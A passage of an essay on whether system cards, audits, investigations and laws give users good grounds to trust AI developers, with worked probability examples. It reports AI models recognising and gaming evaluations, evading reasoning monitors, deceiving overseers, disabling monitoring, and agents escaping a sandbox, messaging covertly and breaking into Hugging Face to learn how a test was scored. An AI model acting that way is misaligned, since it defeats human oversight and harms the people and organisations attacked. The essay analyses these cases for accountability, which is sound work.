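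The separation is fragile, though. If trust were worth 20, the unsound developer would accept the tests because it would gain 5 by doing so. The same act may therefore separate small companies but not those that could win a billion customers. Costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to soundness. A small, sound company that would have to pay 12 for outside testing declines it, and users may mistake the company for an unsound one. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, recommend that the industry favour evidence that is expensive to produce, and they acknowledge this risk to smaller companies. They count comprehensive documentation as expensive evidence. That was reasonable in 2022, but AI can now draft a long, polished document in minutes, so length has become a poor sign of effort.

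A test that costs all developers the same can still separate sound developers from unsound ones if the sound ones are more likely to pass. Suppose 90% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones would pass, and only those who pass gain users' trust, which is worth 10 to them. Before the cost of the test, a sound developer can expect to gain 9 and an unsound one 2. If the test costs 4, only the sound developer has a reason to take it.

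If the test costs only 1, both sound and unsound developers take it, so readers have to look at the result. Suppose a reader starts out 60% sure that a developer is sound, and that sound developers pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. There is then a 54% chance that the developer is sound and passes (90% of 60%), and an 8% chance that it is unsound and passes (20% of 40%). A pass raises the reader's confidence that the developer is sound to 54/62, or about 87%, while a failure lowers it to about 16%. A pass is good evidence, but it still leaves roughly one chance in eight that the developer is unsound.

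### Why good results fall short of proof

No developer can test everything. If a model completes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. A developer whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could therefore honestly report a perfect test record and still harm thousands of people in the first week.

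This limit also holds only if real use resembles the tests, which it doesn't for a family with a child if the tests were mostly bookings for adults. Manzini and colleagues add that some behaviour appears only when someone tries an unfamiliar kind of input. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between the values a developer intends, the values it builds into a system, and the values the system realises in practice. A statement of principles is evidence about intentions, and a test before release is evidence about the design, but only use can provide evidence about what happens in practice.

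Models can also recognise tests. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Manzini and colleagues list among cases of companies betraying their customers, is a close parallel. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official test and applied the full emission controls only then, so regulators could learn very little about emissions on the road from the measurements, though these were accurate. An AI model can do this without anyone programming it to. According to Help Net Security, both 5.2 models said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

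*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the card measures the problem. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

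It is less obvious how a reader should account for the 43% of tests that the model recognised. Excluding them turns a perfect record in 10,000 tests into a perfect record in 5,700, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate modestly, from 0.03% to about 0.05%. That correction may be too small, because the tests that offer a temptation are the strangest and so may be the ones the model is most likely to recognise. The remaining 5,700 would then be mostly routine tasks that even a badly misaligned model would do properly. In the earlier example, if recognising tests let 80% of unsound developers' models pass instead of 20%, a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 60% to only 63%.

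cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often this awareness occurs but offered little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, not even the direction. The direction is a real question. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might do something it would never do to real people, on the theory that nobody is there to be hurt. Claude's attacks on real companies earlier in 2026 happened while it believed its targets were simulated. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, suggests measuring how good models are at evading this kind of assessment, and using the answer to decide how far to trust the assessment.

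Selective reporting weakens a document even if every number in it is correct. If each developer takes five independent tests like the earlier one, which 20% of unsound developers pass, and publishes only one that it passed, an unsound developer has a 67% chance of having a pass to publish. A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests will raise their confidence that the developer is sound from 60% to 87%, as before, but should raise it only to 69%.

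When a developer publishes unflattering results, readers have some reason to trust the rest of the document, because a company that published only good news would have left those results out. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions.

Honest reports can also be incomplete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts before its July report of three attacks by Claude on real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August because it was assembling material for an outside organisation, METR, to review, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding this incident, and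 it published the correction. But anyone who relied on the July report had the wrong number of incidents and thought the earliest was in April.

### Promises and sacrifices

Documents also contain promises, and a developer can withdraw a promise after people have begun to rely on it. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It kept publishing its plans and risk assessments.

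Critics were not persuaded. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision and that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors would carry on, and it may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But a company has the most to lose from keeping such a promise when its competitors are gaining on it. An unsound developer could have made the same promise at little risk if it expected to drop it before having to pause. Manzini and colleagues report in a footnote that breaking such commitments often has few concrete repercussions, while making them can immediately improve a company's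 reputation.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that could help develop new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold isn't necessarily weaker, since a company may have set the old one badly. But a reader who compares two reports has to check whether "below the threshold" means the same thing in both.

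A developer that gives something up for safety provides better evidence of its commitment than one that only promises to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported that the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Outsiders could see that the company had not released a product it could have sold, even though they couldn't check the tests.

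An unsound developer might have done the same for selfish reasons. A model that deceives its users is a worse product, and a scandal could hurt the company more than a delay. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If 90% of sound developers and 45% of unsound ones would have shelved such a model, the decision should raise a reader's confidence that the developer is sound from 60% to 75%. That is a smaller increase than the pass in the earlier example provides, but a much larger one than another self-written card would. The decision was also made under one set of pressures, and a developer with less money or a stronger rival might decide differently next time.

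### Claims precise enough to be wrong

A developer can strengthen its documentation by making claims that others could prove false. Miles Brundage and colleagues argue for this in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They call a claim verifiable if people can use evidence and argument to assess whether it is true, even if no machine-checked proof can settle it. In one of their examples, a user who wants to translate sensitive documents needs to know whether the service protects privacy as well as its developer claims. To make such checks possible, Brundage and his colleagues recommend that developers keep records of how they built and ran a system, share incident reports, and pay people who find safety flaws or bias.

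If a travel assistant's documentation says "We always put travellers first", no traveller could show that the claim is false. But a single invoice could refute "Since January 1, no hotel has paid us or any of our suppliers to influence our rankings." Making this second claim is risky only for a developer that sells its rankings, so the claim can help readers distinguish that developer from one that doesn't, provided there is a fair chance that such an invoice would come out.

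Current documents contain some claims that outsiders can check and some that they can't. In a test on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards turned off. Someone with the list and access to both models could repeat that test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also reported that a security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic doesn't name the firm, so readers can't ask it which models it tested or what it counted as a bug.

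The August Risk Report comes closer to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole argument. The third claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting the model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it in four ways: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, an examination of how the company trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic thinks each of these alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

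Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that was good at recognising tests could undermine the alignment tests, and also the lessons from earlier models if those rested on similar tests. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The report's phrase "very unlikely" is also hard to prove wrong. Readers could reasonably take it to mean one chance in twenty or one in a thousand, which would lead to very different decisions.

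Many developers disclose much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had revised the indicators, so the two averages are not fully comparable. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

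The scores measure disclosure, and a company can disclose bad practices. A developer that reported selling places in its hotel rankings would be more transparent than one that ranked hotels honestly but didn't disclose how. Still, a low score means users have little published information to judge by. It is also a mild warning, since a company with good results has more reason to publish them.

### Who reads the documents, and how

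Few users will read a system card. Liao and Sundar draw on research into how people judge websites. According to that research, people with the ability and motivation to examine the content do so, while everyone else relies on rules of thumb, such as trusting whatever an authority has approved. Someone who sees that an assistant comes with a long technical report may conclude that it must be safe, without reading the report. Liao and Sundar describe a similar mistake, in which people assume that an AI system that can explain itself must also be capable.

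One proposal sets three conditions for a good indication of trustworthiness. The developer has to use it truthfully, it has to be relevant to how trustworthy the model is, and it has to lead its intended audience to trust the model about as much as it deserves. A system card may well meet the first two and fail the third. For example, a man who trusts his assistant because he likes its voice would probably be reassured by the mere existence of a card, and just as reassured if its results were alarming.

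*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, breaks the assessment into steps, any of which can fail. Evidence has to be relevant and available, and the user has to notice it and give it the right weight. The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5 was relevant to users, and Anthropic had made it available in the system card, but hardly any users would have noticed it there. Most who heard about it presumably did so through the press. The paper's model includes this kind of indirect route, with one person's assessment becoming evidence for the next. A developer can therefore help ordinary users by writing for expert readers, if those experts are numerous and independent enough to pass on bad news as well as good.

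Users can also have difficulty weighing the evidence. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a few personal experiences influence lay people's opinion of a system more than large-scale testing does. This is usually a mistake when judging competence, since four bookings are much weaker evidence than 10,000 well-designed tests. It is more excusable when the seller ran the tests, because the seller may have a reason to mislead the user, while she saw the results of her own four bookings herself.

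A developer could respond by publishing a few simple figures that anyone can understand, but this has its own drawback. In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), Nguyen argues that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If experts have to justify everything to outsiders, they may invent reasons that sound better to the public. Or they may limit themselves to decisions they can justify in public terms, which is worse because it changes the work itself. Nguyen accepts that outside scrutiny helps to catch corruption and bias, but argues that it also makes experts less free to use what they know.

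If a company expects outsiders to judge it by its published scores, people inside who have only a hunch that something is wrong with a model will find it harder to argue against releasing it, and the company will release the model with the best scores. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, illustrates this danger. The evidence against releasing it was a feeling among some expert testers, which is hard to report as a score.

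This is a reason to be careful about what developers have to report, but it doesn't justify reporting nothing, because a developer that sells its rankings could then hide the fact by claiming that its reasons are too subtle for customers. Developers could also let expert testers record their doubts in the system card in their own words, without a score to support them. That would have given OpenAI's customers some warning before the update reached them.

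## Whether outside checks can take the place of trust

Hospital patients rarely know their surgeon's motives. They rely on the hospital because surgeons need licences, professional bodies set rules, and patients can sue for negligence. Manzini and colleagues mention hospitals as a place where people rely on such rules instead of on trust. No system card can prove that an AI developer means well, but if users could rely on developers as patients rely on hospitals, a family could book a holiday with an AI assistant without having to work out its developer's motives.

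### Assured reliance

The idea comes from *Data for sale* (Graham, 2021), a paper on whether patients should let companies use their health records. Graham calls it confidence, or "assured reliance", and gives the example of hiring a lawyer. Her degree and licence are evidence of her competence, and her client can seek a remedy in court if she fails him. He can therefore rely on her even if she cares only about money and her reputation. Similarly, drivers go through a green light because they know the traffic rules, even though they know nothing about the other drivers.

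Graham thinks companies are poor objects of trust, because their duty to shareholders may conflict with patients' interests and outsiders can't watch them closely enough to verify their motives. Besides, people share health data to get better medicine, not to have a relationship with a company, so its motives matter less if the results are good. Similarly, the family planning a holiday wants a good hotel and wouldn't much mind if the hotel rankings were honest only because of fear of a fine.

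*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of AI in diagnosing rare diseases, criticizes Graham for not clearly distinguishing assured reliance from ordinary reliance. The careful user's case helps show the difference. She relied on the assistant because it had made four good bookings, but those did not show what the developer would do once hotels offered it money. If the law had banned secret payments and inspectors had looked for them, she would have had a reason to expect honest rankings even after the offer.

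Assured reliance can also be misplaced. In another of Graham's examples, someone buys a genetic test directly from a company, wrongly assuming that only reliable tests can be sold. A user who assumes that somebody must have checked the hotel rankings may be making the same mistake.

*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case for medical AI. It argues that enforceable law should come first and that trust may develop later. Until then, a company that patients are asked to trust can choose whether to betray them, even if it has a voluntary code of ethics. The paper also cites legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seemed to protect technology companies, while doctors had to answer for defects in the AI tools they chose. Medicine has professional duties and ways of enforcing them that AI lacks, so it is a better guide to the protections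 users of AI assistants could have than to those they have now.

### Whether oversight weakens integrity

Angeliki Kerasidou, who co-wrote that paper, argued in 2016 that oversight makes medical researchers easier to rely on but doesn't make the public trust them more. The two papers are compatible because the later one recommends law as a basis for reliance without claiming that trust will follow. Kerasidou also discusses people who take medicines without believing that drug companies have any goodwill towards them. In her view, their apparent trust in the companies is really trust in the system that regulates them. Trust in a regulator would also be enough for many users of AI assistants, even if they disliked the company behind the product.

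Oversight would be harder to defend if it made developers behave worse. Kerasidou reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit feared research ethics committees would corrupt researchers' integrity and lead to more unethical behaviour. The sociologist Susan Shapiro argued that requiring insurance against dishonesty discourages organisations from disciplining themselves, which makes dishonesty more likely.

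*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) describes how outside checks can reward the wrong behaviour. Governments judge schools and hospitals by whatever is easy to measure, which gives schools a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers and hospitals a reason to favour the procedures that shorten their waiting lists fastest. A regulator that scored travel assistants on completed bookings would likewise reward a developer whose assistant booked the first hotel it found.

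This is a good objection to bad targets but a weak one to banning secret payments. A developer that would sell its rankings if nobody were checking has little integrity for a ban to damage. The worry is more serious for engineers who already care about users and might spend their time producing evidence for inspectors instead of improving the product. O'Neill would still keep accountability, but she would have people with enough time and experience judge the work itself, and would give professionals some freedom to decide how to do it.

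In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill points out that polls showed trust declining over decades when accountability became stricter. This is weak evidence that accountability caused the decline, because scandals could have caused both, and O'Neill herself warns that polls record people's attitudes and not whom they rely on. For example, people who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them when they are in trouble.

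### Who checks the checkers

Outside checks also move the need for trust to the people who do them. Auditors examine a company's accounts, O'Neill says, but someone has to judge whether the auditors are trustworthy. She thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that "at some point we just have to trust."

Graham concedes part of this. A rule might require companies to test medical software on "representative" data, but nobody can specify in advance what counts as representative in every case. Whoever interprets the rule needs the public's trust, so he gives the job to independent regulators rather than the companies. A rule that assistants must rank hotels "in the user's interest" would need similar interpretation.

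A check can be useful even if nobody has proved the checker honest, so the regress doesn't make outside checks worthless. In the previous section's example, a reader who was 60% sure that a developer was sound became 87% sure after it passed a test that 90% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones would pass. The table shows how sure the reader should be after a pass if there is also some chance that the tester passes everybody, perhaps because the developers pay its fees.

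| Chance that the tester passes everybody | Reader's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 87% |

Even a tester who may well be useless provides some evidence. If a regulator inspects testers and cuts the chance that a tester passes everybody from 50% to 10%, a pass raises the reader's confidence that the developer is sound by a further 13 percentage points. Another body that inspects the regulator and cuts the chance to 1% adds fewer than four. More layers cannot raise that confidence above 87%, because even an honest tester passes one unsound developer in five. After a layer or two, improving the test helps more than adding another layer. If only 5% of unsound developers could pass an honest tester, the reader's confidence would reach 90% even with a 10% chance that the tester passes everybody.

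Layered outside checks work only if the layers don't all fail together. If the tester, the regulator and the regulator's inspector see only the records the developer chooses to hand over, one missing file can mislead all three.

The regress can reasonably stop at an independent body with a reputation to lose, but only if its failures are likely to come to light. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $2 million by overlooking a fault, and would lose $50 million of other business if anyone found out. Overlooking the fault pays unless the chance of exposure is above 4%. The auditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, overlooked faults in its accounts even though they had a great deal of reputation to lose. It is safer to rely on a consumer group that publishes its method for testing hotel rankings, because a newspaper or a rival group can repeat the test.

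California has begun to regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI company's compliance with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors can also seek a government credential as an "independent verification organization". Newsom later ordered officials to move some deadlines up by about a year.

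The laws address auditors who pass every developer, but they don't require any developer to be audited. An audit can reduce a developer's legal liability, which gives developers some incentive to get one, but those with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to.

### An inquiry on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators mostly get their access from the companies they evaluate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR their most capable internal models and much unpublished information for a report in May 2026. METR's report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

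In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said they were trying to steal the solutions to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Contrary to OpenAI's first account, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so locking up the answers more securely would not have removed their motive.

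An outside inquiry corrected the public account of a serious failure within weeks, but OpenAI set the terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on the company's premises. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, its planned remedies, or a later break-in by agents to its infrastructure. Readers can therefore learn from the report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well.

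OpenAI could also remove any unpublished information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

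METR's visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days, but after METR pointed out gaps in what it had seen and asked for more access, the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the first version of the findings rested on less complete evidence, and a less willing company could have refused to provide more.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR has to protect its reputation with both the public and developers, and harsh criticism could improve its standing with the public while damaging it with developers.

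In a comment about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently severe incidents. METR itself wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Legal powers would secure such access even when a company has something to hide, which is when access matters most.

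### What a false claim costs

A developer's statement is better evidence if the developer would be penalized for lying, and several laws now impose such penalties. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have powers to verify what the companies say.

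SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers amended the bill to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith and to cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a lie has a one in ten chance of being discovered, a $1 million penalty costs the developer $100,000 on average, which is very little compared with the value of a major product launch. Embarrassment probably deters developers more. The Act's whistleblower protections may therefore matter more than its fines, although the amendments excluded contractors from them.

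The Act also leaves much unchecked. Developers must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators "if any", so they don't have to use them. They can redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, and the state keeps confidential their assessments of models used only inside the company. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could lie about its hotel rankings without breaking the rule.

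A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the rule against false statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to say nothing about it. Companies must still publish a safety framework and risk assessments, which limits the problem, but they can stay silent in interviews and blog posts, where they might otherwise have been franker. The exemption for statements made in good faith has some value here, even if it looks like a loophole, because it protects people who are honest but mistaken.

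The European Union's AI Act carries much larger penalties. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones also to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for breaking the main rules or for giving misleading answers to its requests. But much of the documentation goes to officials and to other companies that build on the model, so users benefit only if the Commission asks good questions. The rules for models, like a system card, don't cover paid rankings that a travel company adds.

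Ordinary consumer law applies more broadly. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he alleges OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive because its models cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. He also alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab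 has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

The suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any fraudulent business practice. A developer that falsely claimed that no hotel paid for its ranking could face a similar case, even if nobody had died. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation, court orders, and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The total penalty would depend on what a court counts as a violation. It would be trivial if the court counted each false statement, but $250 million if it counted each of 100,000 misled customers.

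Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and somebody has to notice the harm first. They may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. The complaint's figure of more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing came from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office. Bonta also cites the company's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to look too closely for such failures. Laws that require companies to report incidents help by reducing what they gain from keeping quiet. SB 53 has such a requirement, but the amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which leaves out many near misses.

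### What users make of a label

Few users will follow any of this, so they need assurance in a simpler form. O'Neill says that a system of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use to decide whom to trust. Many systems do only the first. Her example is a consent form so detailed that patients sign it without understanding it. The doctor may be trustworthy, but the form doesn't help the patient see this.

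A certification label can show users that an AI system has passed an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about such labels. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection but did less to settle doubts about how well a system performs.

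Those results show that labels can raise trust, but not that they help people judge which assistants deserve it. A label that raised trust equally in honest and dishonest assistants would have done well in the survey. Older research on sharing health data suggests that this is a real danger. *A systematic literature review of health consumer attitudes* reports a finding that people care less about the nature of a safeguard than about knowing that there is one. If users of assistants react in the same way, a developer could reassure them almost as well with a weak audit as with a strong one.

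A more informative label would name the property tested and the date, such as "No hotel paid for its ranking (checked in October 2026)". The assistant should lose the label when its developer fails a later test or changes the ranking system. A single grade for the whole assistant would be easier to read, but O'Neill's criticism of school league tables applies to it. The tables are easy to understand only because they treat a top mark as worth the same in every subject, which many people doubt. Similarly, an assistant could get an overall B for mediocre flight searches and honest rankings, or for excellent searches and rankings that hotels can buy.

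Even a well-designed label can certify something other than what the user needs to know. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Regulators have to decide which risks to accept, since they can't ban everything that might go wrong. But a risk can be acceptable to society even though the product doesn't deserve a particular user's trust. If an assistant ranks hotels in a way that costs each family an extra $50, nobody's life is in danger, and a regulator could reasonably spend its time on medical devices instead. The assistant would be legal to sell, but the family would be wrong to take that as a sign that it was ranking hotels in their interest.
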